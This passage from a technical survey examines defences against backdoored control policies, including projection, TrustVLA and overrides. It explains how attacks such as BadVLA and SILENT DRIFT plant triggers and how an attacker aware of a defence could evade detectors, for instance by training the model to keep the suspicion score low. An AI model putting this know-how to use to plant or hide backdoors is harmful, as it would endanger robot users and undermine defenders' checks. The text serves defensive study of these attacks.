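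These tests are also easy because the controller has only two actions, one that maintains service and one that degrades it, and the first is always correct. A repair that blanked out the observation would score 100% as long as the policy chose the first action on a blank input. The tests therefore can't show whether the projection preserves the information a real controller needs. Most of the measured damage comes from a fixed penalty for choosing the harmful action. When the penalty was set to zero, the attack lowered the return only to −0.16.

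Recovery stayed at 100% even with $n=8$, which the paper describes both as eight clean states and as eight clean episodes. Eight states can span at most eight directions, fewer than the 20 the defence is meant to keep. Either $n$ counts episodes, or a very rough subspace is enough to pass the test.

### Triggers that overlap the legitimate signal

In another experiment, the attacker can use the whole disturbance. This experiment includes BadRL and SleeperNets as well as TrojDRL and Q-Incept. BadRL poisons only the training steps where the choice of action matters most, and SleeperNets changes rewards after an episode ends.

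| Attack | Share of trigger outside ($\eta$) | Length left inside | Loss recovered by projection | Loss recovered by autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 74% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 89% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 93% | 0% | 100% |

Recovery rises with $\eta$, but four attacks are too few to show where between 67% and 98% the projection starts to work. An attacker who knows about the defence could respond by disturbing the measurements in ways they already vary during normal operation.

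The autoencoder in the last column is a neural network trained to compress clean observations and reconstruct them. It can follow curved patterns in the data that a flat subspace misses, so it can turn a triggered observation into something close to a clean one. But it was evaluated on the same two-action test, where a network that ignored its input and always returned an average clean observation might have scored just as well. *Recover Triggered States* describes another learned repair, in which a network approximates the environment's dynamics and predicts the clean state that should replace the triggered one.

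Contaminated calibration data can also undermine the projection. When a tenth of the observations used to estimate the subspace contained the trigger, recovery from BadRL fell from 99.9% to zero, because the estimated subspace included the trigger's directions.

*ORAN-DEFEND* also includes a detector, which measures the length of the part that the projection removes, $\lVert o-Po\rVert$. If this length exceeds the 99th percentile for clean observations, the system raises an alert. The algorithm projects every observation, flagged or not, and the policy acts on the result.

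Using the detector as a gate would not protect against any more triggers, because the detector and the repair depend on the same quantity. A trigger inside the safe subspace passes through the projection unchanged and leaves nothing for the detector to measure. On the three attacks that the projection failed to stop, the detector's AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.62, and some triggered observations looked more normal than clean ones. A small neural network separated triggered from clean observations perfectly, but only after training on labelled examples of the trigger, which a real defender would not have.

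### What projection costs when no trigger is present

An always-on repair changes the policy's input on every step of its working life. Yu and colleagues ran Bharti and colleagues' projection on three Atari games, with these average scores:

| Game | No trigger, undefended | No trigger, projected | Trigger, undefended | Trigger, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445.3 | 212.2 | 33.1 | 220.7 |
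| Space Invaders | 722.2 | 281.8 | 114.1 | 428.9 |
| Seaquest | 1,662.8 | 901.5 | 141.2 | 825.1 |

In Breakout, the projected agent scored about the same with and without the trigger. The projection removed the trigger, but it also removed so much of the screen that the agent lost half its clean score.

On these numbers, the projection raises a Breakout agent's average score only if more than 55% of games contain the trigger. If a fraction $q$ of games contain it, the undefended agent averages $445.3-412.2q$ and the projected agent averages $212.2+8.5q$. A car owner might accept worse average performance to avoid a rare crash, but not if the projected policy drives badly enough to crash without a trigger.

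The loss may be smaller with a better estimate of the subspace. When Yu and colleagues timed the defence, they estimated the subspace from ten episodes of at most 2,000 steps, or no more than 20,000 frames, many of them nearly identical. Bharti and colleagues used 32,768. If the scores in the table come from the same estimate, the replication probably understates how well the defence works. Chen and colleagues found a much smaller loss in their own replication, so projection need not halve the score.

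Projection is also slow for images. Each frame requires up to $D^2$ multiplications, or about 800 million for Breakout. Running 1,000 episodes per game took Yu and colleagues 1.29 hours with projection and 13.75 minutes without it. For the network controller, projection takes a trivial amount of computation, about 6,400 multiplications per step.

The argument for accepting these drawbacks is that an always-on repair cannot miss the first triggered step. Bharti and colleagues give an example in which one step is enough. An agent can go right for an immediate reward of 1 and nothing afterwards, or go left for nothing now and a reward of 1 on every later step. With $\gamma=0.99$, going left is worth 99. If a trigger appears once and sends the agent right, the agent loses nearly all of that value, even though its reward on that step is higher than usual. A gate that opened one step late could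 not prevent the loss.

### How BadVLA plants its trigger

Gated repair has had its most detailed tests on robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, with BadVLA as one of the attacks. *BadVLA* (2025) assumes that a customer pays an outside company to train the model. The company can change the training data and objective but has no influence after delivery.

The attack divides the model into a perception module, which turns images into internal features, and the later modules that turn those features into movements. The first stage of training changes only how the model perceives. For clean images $x_i$ and the same images with the trigger added, $x'_i$, it minimizes

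$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert f_\theta(x_i)-f_{\text{ref}}(x_i)\rVert^2-\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert f_\theta(x'_i)-f_\theta(x_i)\rVert^2$$

where $f_\theta$ gives the features of the model in training and $f_{\text{ref}}$ those of an untouched copy. The first term keeps the features of clean images where they were. The second pushes the features of triggered images as far away as possible, with a strength set by $\alpha$.

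In the second stage, the attacker freezes the perception module and trains the rest of the model on clean data alone, so the later modules learn to do the task well from clean features. When the trigger appears after delivery, these modules receive features unlike any in their training, and the arm moves erratically without the attacker having to specify a wrong movement.

*BadVLA* tests the attack on the OpenVLA model in LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, with three triggers: a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick. The backdoored models completed 93% to 100% of tasks without a trigger and 0% to 5% with one. Two simpler ways of poisoning the model left it unable to do any task even without the trigger. The trigger's position in the image made little difference, and a patch covering 1% of the image still had an effect, though a weaker one than larger patches had.

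BadVLA is unusually easy to detect from inside the model because its training objective rewards abnormal features. This probably explains why *TMT* caught every BadVLA run but missed a sixth of GoBA runs, in which the arm moves competently towards the wrong object.

### Scoring the evidence at each layer

TrustVLA, the defence by Fu and colleagues, changes an image only after a detector has flagged it. The user needs access to the model's hidden activations and attention weights, as well as a few clean episodes collected where the robot will work. TrustVLA needs no examples of the trigger and does not retrain the model.

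The detector examines every token, including those that represent patches of the camera image, at every layer. It passes the token's activations through the model's output layer, which scores each of the $V$ entries in the model's vocabulary, and adds up the exponentials of those scores. The total, $E$, is the token's evidence, and its uncertainty is

$$u=\frac{V}{E+2V}$$

More evidence means less uncertainty, and in a clean scene the uncertainty varies across the image. Fu and colleagues suggest that a trigger multiplies every token's evidence by a similar factor, which evens out these differences. Suppose two clean tokens have evidence $V$ and $8V$, with uncertainties of 0.33 and 0.10. If a trigger multiplies the evidence of both by ten, the uncertainties fall to 0.08 and 0.01, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.23 to 0.07.

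The score $R$ sums five measurements, each relative to its usual value in clean episodes. It rises when the average or minimum uncertainty is low, when the largest or late-layer evidence is high, and when first-layer uncertainty varies more than usual across the image. The threshold is a high percentile of clean scores plus a safety margin. If $R$ is below it, the image passes to the policy unchanged.

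### Finding the trigger and painting over it

When $R$ exceeds the threshold, TrustVLA searches for a small image region that accounts for the high score. It starts with attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each token when processing the others. It shortlists the eight image tokens whose share of attention rises most in the late layers compared with the average over all layers. It then builds compact regions around them, each covering at most 16 of the image's 256 tokens, or about 6%.

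Attention alone would be a poor guide, because a model that is about to pick up a bowl also attends to the bowl. TrustVLA therefore masks each candidate region and recomputes the score $R$. A region qualifies only if masking it brings $R$ back down to the clean threshold. The program chooses a qualifying region that lowers $R$ a lot for its size, fills it in from the surrounding image (inpainting), and gives the result to the policy. If no region qualifies, the system enters a fail-safe mode, which reports the problem and should stop the robot instead of guessing at a repair.

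Fu and colleagues compared this search with a version that used only attention. On BadVLA's triggered episodes, the full method completed 88.4% of tasks and the attention-only version 74.0%. The full method did better on all four task sets and gained most on LIBERO-10, the most cluttered. In one experiment on the Goal set, however, the full method completed only 74.0% of tasks, while versions without its last step, which merges neighbouring regions with similar effects, completed 84.5% to 87.0%. In the main experiment, the full method completed 88.6% on Goal. The difference between its two Goal results is too large to be chance, and Fu and colleagues say only that the two experiments followed different protocols.

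### Results in simulation

The main experiment used BadVLA and a second attack, INFUSE, which hides the backdoor in parts of the model that later fine-tuning hardly changes. Each percentage below comes from 500 episodes. Without a defence, the triggered models failed every episode.

| Attack | Task set | No trigger, undefended | No trigger, TrustVLA | Trigger, TrustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | Spatial | 97.8% | 98.2% | 97.6% |
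| BadVLA | Object | 98.6% | 99.0% | 90.6% |
| BadVLA | Goal | 98.0% | 97.8% | 88.6% |
| BadVLA | LIBERO-10 | 94.0% | 92.8% | 84.0% |
| INFUSE | Spatial | 97.6% | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| INFUSE | Object | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.4% |
| INFUSE | Goal | 95.8% | 95.0% | 93.4% |
| INFUSE | LIBERO-10 | 92.6% | 92.4% | 86.6% |

Fu and colleagues summarize these results as residual attack success, the share of the defended model's normal success that the trigger still eliminates. It averaged 7.0% for BadVLA and 2.2% for INFUSE. Two always-on repairs, heavy image compression and random noise, left it at 100% for both attacks. The noise also lowered the BadVLA model's clean success on LIBERO-10 from 94.0% to 85.0%.

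The detector raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean episodes for either attack. It therefore never altered a clean image, so the small differences between the two clean columns are chance variation between runs. That result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about one in 670 episodes. Even that would be far lower than *TMT*'s rate of one in twelve against GoBA, but *TMT* was tested on tasks it had not been calibrated on, while TrustVLA was calibrated and tested within the same family of tasks.

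The detector raises fewer false alarms when it is calibrated on more clean data. In a separate test on saved measurements from the two attacks, it wrongly flagged 17.2% of clean samples when calibrated on five and 2.5% when calibrated on 40. Fu and colleagues also placed plain white and grey patches in the scene for 40 episodes of one task, and the detector flagged none of them.

Most of the remaining failures come from repairing the wrong region. The detector caught 1,989 of BadVLA's 2,000 triggered episodes. When Fu and colleagues gave the program the trigger's location, inpainting restored success to 96.1% on average, compared with 90.2% when the program had to find it. In a smaller test on LIBERO-10, failures were concentrated in two tasks with several objects close together, where it is hard to cover a trigger without covering something needed for the task.

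Monitoring added 6 to 21 milliseconds to each clean query, on top of just over 100 milliseconds for the policy itself. The search ran on only 3% to 8% of queries in triggered episodes, perhaps because the system reuses a region it has already found. The average times imply that each search takes about 0.4 seconds, which is acceptable for an arm picking up a bowl but too slow for a humanoid losing its balance.

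### Results on a physical arm

Fu and colleagues also tested TrustVLA on a real arm with two cameras, controlled by a different model, π0.5. The trigger was a purple wooden block on the table. Each entry is the number of successes in 30 attempts.

| Task | Clean model, no trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger | Trigger with TrustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the strawberries in a bowl | 26 | 17 | 1 | 15 |
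| Put a block on a plate and stack another on it | 30 | 28 | 1 | 24 |

TrustVLA recovered most of the performance lost to the trigger in both tasks. With the strawberries, it succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts, close to the 17 that the backdoored model managed without the trigger. A customer who knew how well a clean model performed might have noticed before deployment that 17 was low. With 30 attempts, TrustVLA's true success rate for the strawberries could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.

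The physical trials include no runs with TrustVLA switched on and the trigger absent. The zero false-alarm rate therefore comes only from simulation, where lighting and camera positions vary much less than in a workshop.

### Triggers that inpainting cannot remove

TrustVLA can remove only triggers that occupy a small part of the image. It can't paint over a colour filter that covers the whole camera view, or a trigger word in the instruction, like the "carefully" in DropVLA. If the trigger is an object the arm has to pick up, painting over it hides that object from the policy. Fu and colleagues intend the fail-safe for all of these cases, but it depends on the detector noticing them, and the main experiments include none.

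A physical trigger stays on the table after the program removes it from the image. The policy then plans its movements as if the purple block were not there, and could hit it or knock it over. A false patch on the camera feed does not carry this risk. Projection can mislead a policy in a similar way. If a phone's connection fails in a way the clean data never included, projection makes the measurements look more normal than they are, and the controller may not respond to the fault.

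A defense that needs hidden activations cannot be used on a model that a vendor offers only through an interface. The buyer can still use projection, which needs only the observations.

TrustVLA's detector and search both use $R$, so an attacker who knows how TrustVLA works could defeat them by training the model to keep $R$ low when the trigger appears. Fu and colleagues tried two versions of this attack on one task set, with 50 triggered episodes each. The detector still caught every episode, and residual attack success was 6.3% in one version and zero in the other. But a determined attacker could try many other training settings, and both versions started from BadVLA, which depends on making triggered features abnormal.

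The fail-safe also gives an attacker a simpler goal, which is to stop the robot. Anyone who can show it a trigger that TrustVLA detects but cannot repair can do this at will. Stopping an arm on a bench wastes some time, but a walking robot or a moving car would need a backup controller to stop it safely.

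## When an override stays local and when its effects spread

When a defence stops overriding a policy, the policy continues from wherever the override left the machine. The override is local if its effects on later states and on performance die out. Chen and colleagues give two reasons why Plan2Cleanse should stay stable over long runs. First, replanning starts only when the gate detects a trigger, so overrides cannot accumulate along clean trajectories. Second, the planner updates no parameters and stores nothing that could build up. Once the system is back in a normal state, the original policy resumes control.

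This argument rules out drift in the policy's parameters but not in the robot's trajectory. The claim about returning to a normal state also overstates what the algorithm does, because Plan2Cleanse stops overriding as soon as the opponent's current action falls outside the dangerous regions, without checking whether the robot has regained a normal posture.

### Adding up the losses

A result from Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, shows where a defended policy loses return. Researchers now call it the performance difference lemma. Let $V_c(x)$ be the return a clean policy expects from state $x$, and $Q_c(x,a)$ the return if the machine takes action $a$ once and the clean policy chooses every action after that. The loss from taking $a$ is

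$$\ell(x,a)=V_c(x)-Q_c(x,a)$$

The loss averages zero over the clean policy's own actions and is negative for an action that is better than those. Now add up the losses along the path of the defended policy. On average, the loss at step $t$ equals $V_c(x_t)-r_t-\gamma V_c(x_{t+1})$. In the discounted sum, every $V_c$ after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. What remains is the clean policy's return from the start, minus the rewards the defended policy received:

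$$J_{\text{clean}}-J_{\text{defended}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{defended}}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\ell(x_t,a_t)\right]$$

For a backdoored policy, the state $x$ has to include the policy's memory and the trigger status $z_t$, which is 1 while the backdoor is active and 0 otherwise. When $z_t=0$ and the gate is closed, the policy acts like a clean one and the loss averages zero. The other three combinations of trigger and gate account for the whole gap:

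$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{defended}}\sum_t\gamma^t\Big[\underbrace{(1-z_t)\,g_t\,\ell(x_t,a'_t)}_{\text{false alarms}}+\underbrace{z_t(1-g_t)\,\ell(x_t,\pi_{\text{fail}}(x_t))}_{\text{misses}}+\underbrace{z_t\,g_t\,\ell(x_t,a'_t)}_{\text{imperfect replacements}}\Big]$$

If the backdoored policy plays slightly worse than a clean one even without a trigger, as Wang and colleagues' robots did in Sumo, the sum has a fourth term for the remaining steps. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) gives a version of the lemma for a fixed number of steps, which suits games that end.

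A detector with PolicyGuard's error rates in Pong would raise about 99 false alarms in 1,000 steps, miss five triggered steps and catch 15. Suppose a false alarm lowers the score by 0.01 points on average, a miss by 0.3 and a replacement on a triggered step by 0.02. Ignoring the discount, these losses add up to $0.99+1.5+0.3\approx2.8$ points. If the average false alarm lowered the score by 0.05 points, false alarms alone would account for a loss of about five.

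Each loss measures how much return one action gives up, including through its later effects, if the clean policy acts from then on. An override whose effects stay local therefore has a small loss, but one that leaves a robot where it would fall even under a clean policy can lose the return from the rest of the game.

Overrides can also improve performance. Plan2Cleanse's humanoid won more often under attack than a clean one, which suggests that some of its overrides were better than the clean policy's actions. Such gains can hide damage elsewhere, because the win rate measures only the net effect.

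### Errors measured on the wrong states

The sum is over the states that the defended policy visits. Kakade and Langford call the difference between the states two policies visit a "measure mismatch". A defender who tests the gate and the replacement on recordings of clean play therefore measures losses on the wrong states. Guo and Huang's error rates have this limitation.

Another of Kakade and Langford's theorems shows when this matters. Suppose a defence overrides a clean policy at random, with probability $\alpha$ on each step. Let $\bar\ell$ be the average loss per override, measured on the states of clean play, and let $\varepsilon$ be the size of the largest expected gain or loss from an override in any state. The total loss is then at most

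$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\bar\ell+\frac{2\alpha\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

The second term accounts for earlier overrides changing the states in which later ones happen. With $\gamma=0.99$, it is about $0.18\varepsilon$ when the defence overrides one step in 1,000 and $1.8\varepsilon$ when it overrides one in ten. At one in ten, this term can exceed the loss the defender measured. Measurements from clean play are therefore most useful when overrides happen much less than once every 100 steps, which is roughly how far ahead this discount factor counts future rewards. Even then, the measurements can be misleading if a few states are much more sensitive than the average.

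### One deviation in a closed loop

A model with a single number shows why the same override can be cheap in one system and expensive in another. Let $e_t$ be the distance between where the machine is and where it would have been under clean behaviour, and let $d_t$ be the push that an override adds:

$$e_{t+1}=\rho\,e_t+d_t$$

The closed-loop factor $\rho$ combines the machine's physics with the policy's corrections. A deviation halves at each step when $\rho$ is 0.5 and grows by 5% at each step when $\rho$ is 1.05. The table shows what happens after a single override causes a deviation of 1.

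| Closed-loop factor | Deviation after 5 steps | Deviation after 50 steps | Sum over the first 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | almost 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| 1.05 | 1.28 | 11.5 | 209 |

If the machine loses reward in proportion to its deviation, the last column gives the loss from the override over those steps. The same override causes about 100 times as much loss with a factor of 1.05 as with a factor of 0.5.

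The effects of repeated overrides add up. If each step multiplies the existing deviation by 0.5, a push of 1 on every step would keep the deviation below 2. If the factor is 1.05, six pushes of 1 in the same direction, ten steps apart, bring the deviation to about 28.

A learned policy is unlikely to have the same factor everywhere, because it learned to correct only the deviations that occurred in training. Suppose the factor is 0.5 up to a deviation of 1.8 and 1.05 beyond that. A single override stays local, but four in a row produce deviations of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and the fourth takes the machine out of the region where the policy can correct itself. The deviation then doubles about every 14 steps, even if the overrides stop. If each override were followed by one step without one, the deviation would never exceed 1.34, however long the overrides continued.

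### Compounding errors in imitation learning

A policy trained to copy recorded demonstrations has a similar problem, because it makes occasional mistakes and has to continue from the states they lead to. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives two limits on the policy's extra cost over $T$ steps compared with the demonstrator, when each step costs between 0 and 1. If the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the states the demonstrator visits, the extra cost can reach $T^2\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is instead the error rate on the states the policy itself visits, and the demonstrator could recover from any of the policy's mistakes at an extra cost of at most $u$, the limit is $uT\epsilon$.

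In a task of 100 steps with an error rate of 0.001, the learner makes about 0.1 mistakes per run. If recovering from a mistake adds at most 2 to the total cost, the expected extra cost is at most 0.2. If one mistake can ruin every later step, the expected extra cost can be as high as 10. If we treat the clean policy as the demonstrator and a bad override as the mistake, $u$ is an upper bound on the loss $\ell$. Ross and colleagues note that $u$ stays small if the demonstrator can return within a few steps to states close to those it would normally visit.

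Some tasks offer no such way to recover. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the growth with $T^2$ to the learner's inability to get back on track after a mistake. It proves that no learning algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case without further assumptions, even if it can ask the demonstrator what to do.

Robots with continuous actions can do worse still. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, extend the single-number model to many dimensions. They call a system stable if two runs with states $x$ and $x'$ and inputs $u$ and $u'$ always satisfy

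$$\lVert x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\rVert\le C\rho^t\lVert x_1-x'_1\rVert+\sum_{k=1}^{t}C\rho^{t-k}\lVert u_k-u'_k\rVert$$

with $\rho<1$. The constant $C$ allows a deviation to grow for a while before it shrinks. If the system is stable in this sense under the learned policy, and the policy responds smoothly to changes in state, the extra cost is at most a fixed multiple of the total error in its actions. The multiple does not depend on the length of the run.

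A stable demonstrator does not guarantee a stable copy. Simchowitz and colleagues construct systems that settle down both on their own and under the demonstrator's control. But for any method that learns a smooth, deterministic policy from the recordings alone, the error on at least one of these systems grows as $1.05^T$ until it reaches a fixed ceiling. The recordings are consistent with two different systems, so the learner cannot determine which one it has, and a controller that stabilizes one can destabilize the other.

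This matters because Wang and colleagues trained their backdoored robots to imitate recordings. A normal win rate without the trigger shows that such a robot copies well along its usual path, but it may still correct deviations less well than the policy it learned from. The theorem does not apply directly to these robots, because they have memory and the theorem covers only policies without memory. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that demonstrations covering enough different states can prevent the problem.

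### Drift inside an action chunk

Many vision-language-action models execute a whole series of movements, called a chunk, before they look at the scene again. Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SILENT DRIFT*, designed a backdoor that exploits this gap. Each action in the chunk is a change in the arm's position, so $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t$. If the backdoor adds a small deviation $\delta_i$ to each action, the arm ends a chunk of $K$ actions

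$$\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\delta_i$$

away from where it should be. An error of one millimetre per step becomes five centimetres over a chunk of 50. Within the chunk, the closed-loop factor is exactly 1, because nothing pulls the arm back.

The deviation in each action grows gradually, following a smooth polynomial, so the motion contains no sudden jerk for a safety filter to catch. The trigger appears only during the final approach to an object, when little time is left to correct the arm. On the LIBERO household tasks, the attack succeeded 93.2% of the time with under 2% of the training data poisoned, and the model still completed 95.3% of tasks when the trigger was absent.

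A gate that runs once per query cannot interrupt a chunk that is already under way. This also applies to an override's replacement chunk. If the replacement is biased by one millimetre per action, it drifts as far as an attacker's chunk with the same bias. Shorter chunks limit the drift, and with ten actions per chunk, the arm would be only one centimetre off by the next query.

Xu and colleagues argue that a policy that observes its environment before every action keeps its deviation within a fixed multiple of the largest single error, but this holds only if the policy corrects the errors it observes. While the backdoor is active, the policy may add a new deviation with each observation. Frequent observation therefore helps a policy recover from a bad override, but it does not stop a backdoor whose trigger is still visible.

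Chunking can also reduce compounding errors, as it did in a simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues that executed four or eight actions at a time. In their system, deviations die out without correction, but errors compound when the policy reacts to them wrongly. The arm in *SILENT DRIFT* needs the policy's corrections to get back on course, so longer gaps between observations make its errors worse.

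In the same simulation, applying no input caused larger errors at first, but they did not accumulate, and this approach eventually did better than every learned policy. Applying no input could be a good override in a system like that, but it would usually make a humanoid in mid-stride fall.

### Getting back to familiar states

An override's effects die out only if it leaves the machine in a state from which the original policy performs well. The published methods for choosing a replacement action do not aim for this directly. Plan2Cleanse maximizes reward over the next few steps, and BehaviorGuard chooses a recorded action based on the current time step. A planner could penalize unfamiliar states in its score, but it would then need recordings of clean play, which Plan2Cleanse was designed to do without.

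A Simplex backup comes closest to keeping an override local, because it acts only within a recoverable region. The "gatekeeper" filter in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) lets the main policy continue only while the system can still switch safely to the backup. It does not ensure a safe return to the main policy, because a state that is safe for a cautious backup can be one the main policy did not encounter in training.

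A replacement planned in an imperfect simulator may not stabilize the real machine. *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses* (Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu, 2026) used two learned models to design controllers for a simulated flexible arm that has to balance upright. One controller brought the arm back from a deep bend. The other let it hit the ground within 0.46 seconds, because its model had missed the one bending motion through which the arm loses balance. A planner with such a model could give a high rating to an action that makes a fall more likely.

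An override can also cause further false alarms if it leads to unfamiliar states and the gate treats those states as suspicious. Let $m$ be the average number of extra overrides each override directly causes. If $m$ is below 1, a false alarm leads to $1/(1-m)$ overrides in total on average, which is two when $m=0.5$ and ten when $m=0.9$. If $m$ reaches 1, a single false alarm can start a series that does not end by itself. No published defence reports $m$.

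### Traces of the trigger

A policy with memory, like the one Wang and colleagues trained, can stay triggered after the gate has closed. If it does, every step is a miss until the memory fades.

A policy without memory can have the same problem if its input covers several steps. The network controller in *ORAN-DEFEND* receives the last 20 time steps, so a disturbance that lasts one step remains in its input for 20 decisions. Atari agents often receive the last four frames together, so a patch stays in their input for three frames after it leaves the screen. The gate has to stay open until the trigger is no longer in any part of the input.

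A defender who can restart the policy could clear its memory after an override. This would also erase any useful information about the opponent, and the policy might need several steps to regain its balance.

An override also stays local only if the trigger ends. If a trigger patch stays on the screen, the gate either stays open or lets the backdoor act. If the gate stays open, the replacement controls the machine for the rest of the run, and performance depends entirely on how well the replacement plays alone. A planner that can correct a few steps may not play well enough to do this, especially if it uses the backdoored policy for its rollouts.

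### Time between switches

Frequent switching can make a machine unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, give a condition that prevents this. They assume that under each controller, the size of the state obeys

$$\lVert x_t\rVert\le\kappa\rho^t\lVert x_0\rVert+\beta W$$

where $W$ is the largest outside disturbance, $\beta$ is its effect on the state, and $\rho<1$. The constant $\kappa\ge1$ allows the state to grow for a while after a controller takes over. If a controller runs for $\tau$ steps, it multiplies the initial state by at most $\kappa\rho^\tau$. The state stays bounded if this number is below 1, which gives a minimum dwell time, the time a controller must run before the next switch:

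$$\tau>\frac{\log\kappa}{\log(1/\rho)}$$

With $\kappa=5$ and $\rho=0.9$, each controller has to run for at least 16 steps. If the controllers alternate every five steps, the state could almost triple with each switch. Sixteen steps leave little margin, because disturbances could still build up to 69 times $\beta W$. With 20 steps, that limit falls to about 14 times $\beta W$.

Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, showed that some switches can follow each other quickly, provided that the average time between them is long enough. Their condition limits the number of switches in any interval of length $\Delta$ to

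$$N\le N_0+\frac{\Delta}{\tau_D}$$

where $\tau_D$ is the average dwell time and $N_0$ allows for a short burst.

A backdoor defence cannot simply require both controllers to run for 16 steps at a time, because an attacker could use all 16 of the original policy's steps, which is more than enough to lose an Atari game. The defence can instead meet the requirement on average, by letting the gate interrupt the policy after a single step but making the replacement then run for $\tau$ steps. Together, the two periods multiply the state by at most $\kappa^2\rho^{\tau+1}$, which is below 1 if $\tau$ is at least 30. Every false alarm would then also last 30 steps, so the replacement would have to play well.

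*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses dwell time in this way, to decide when a safe controller may return control to a faster one. The published backdoor defences have no such rule. Plan2Cleanse makes a new decision at every step. BehaviorGuard chooses between the recorded action and the policy's own with equal probability while its gate is open, so it switches every two steps on average. Both defences may still be stable, because the dwell-time condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. BehaviorGuard's walking robots won about as often under attack as without a trigger.

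The condition also assumes that both controllers are stable, but a backdoored policy can be stable only while its backdoor is inactive. Waiting longer between switches does not help if the failing policy is in control during the wait.

Delays make frequent switching more dangerous. In a simulation in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026), the system needed an average of 1.3 seconds between switches to stay stable when there was no delay, and longer as the delay increased. A planner that is slow to choose each override could therefore destabilize a machine that would tolerate the same overrides without the delay.

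Hespanha and Morse reduced switching by changing controllers only when another one looked better by a fixed margin. A gate could similarly use two thresholds, opening at a high suspicion score and closing only at a much lower one. A score hovering near one threshold would then not open and close the gate on every step.

### Opponents who provoke overrides

The performance difference lemma treats the opponent as part of the environment, so it assumes the opponent follows the same rule against both policies. A real opponent may discover that certain movements cause an override and start using them deliberately.

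Such an opponent could perform the first part of a trigger and then attack. Plan2Cleanse would open its gate and might choose an action that works only against its default simulated opponent.

The opponent can also choose when to provoke an override. Overrides at random times incur the average loss $\bar\ell$, but provoked ones can incur close to the largest loss $\varepsilon$. A defence whose false alarms seem harmless in ordinary play may therefore do badly against an opponent who provokes them whenever the robot is on one leg. Training an opponent against the defended policy would show how large this effect is.

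### What the published scores test

Chen and colleagues support their stability argument with Atari scores from games without a trigger. With the defence on, the agent averaged 1.000 in Pong and 22.93 in Breakout, the same as without it, and the reported variation between runs was also identical. They explain that no replanning takes place when the trigger is absent.

These scores are good evidence that the gate raises few or no false alarms in the two games, but they cannot show whether the effects of an override stay local, because no overrides took place. A defence whose every override ruined the rest of the game would have scored the same.

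The games with a trigger include overrides, but these games are short. Each Pong episode ended at the first point, so an override could not affect the next point. Breakout episodes ended after at most 550 steps. With the trigger on a fifth of the frames, a full-length Breakout game contained about 110 triggered steps, and the defended agent still scored 20.50. This is evidence against a rapid breakdown, at least in a game where a misplaced paddle can return to position within a few frames.

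The result is weaker evidence about slow drift. The agent scored about 2.4 points less than in clean play, but the total for each game doesn't show whether it lost those points evenly or mostly towards the end. Full games of Breakout also last much longer than the shortened games tested here. Yu and colleagues' undefended agents averaged 445 points without a trigger, about 19 times the clean score in the shortened games.

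The walking robots are a harder test because they can fall, but Chen and colleagues report only their win rates. A robot could win because the effects of its overrides stayed local, or because the planner kept repairing the damage from earlier overrides. They also say they saw no progressive instability in long runs, but they do not report how performance changed over time or with the number of overrides.

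### Measuring how far an override spreads

Paired runs would directly measure whether an override's effects stay local. A researcher could copy the simulator's state just before an override, execute the override in one copy and the clean action in the other, and then let the same policy control both, with the same opponent rule and random numbers. The distance between the two copies after 5, 50 and 500 steps would show whether the deviation shrinks, and the difference in their remaining returns would estimate the loss $\ell$. The clean action for a false alarm is the policy's own action. For a triggered step, it has to come from a clean version of the policy, which researchers usually have if they planted the backdoor themselves.

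Both measurements are necessary because a lasting change in position may not affect the result. A robot that ends up half a pace to the left may stay there and win just as often. In Pong, a slightly different bounce can change the ball's path for the rest of the game without favouring either player.

A real machine cannot repeat the same moment, but Nakamura and colleagues describe a way to approximate a repeat. They subtract a model's prediction of the next state from the observed next state and treat the difference as an outside disturbance. They then replay that disturbance in a simulation with another controller. This works only if the model is accurate and disturbances enter the system in a known way.

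Random overrides in clean games would show whether overrides interact. If their effects are local, the lost return should grow roughly in proportion to the number of overrides. A faster increase would mean that each override makes later ones more harmful. The same runs would also give the gate's false-alarm rate in the steps after an override, which tests on undisturbed games cannot measure.

Researchers need a separate test for whether a trigger still affects the policy after the trigger ends. From that point, they could give the same observations to the policy and to a copy that never encountered the trigger. If their action probabilities still differ after the gate has closed, the defence is returning control to the policy too early.

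## Comparison with defences that fine-tune the policy

A fine-tuning defence trains the policy until the trigger no longer affects it. If this works, the policy needs no overrides, even while a trigger stays in view. But the defender needs access to the policy's weights and has to change them without damaging the policy's normal behaviour.

### Finding a trigger and training it away

Most of these defences begin by recovering the trigger from the policy. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 defence for image classifiers, searches for the smallest patch that forces each possible output. If one output needs a much smaller patch than the others, that patch is probably a trigger, and the defender trains the network to ignore it. A defender can use the method on a policy by treating each action as an output. The paper *BIRD* reports that the method often misidentified which policies had backdoors. Patch size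 is a poor guide because ordinary noise patterns can also be small.

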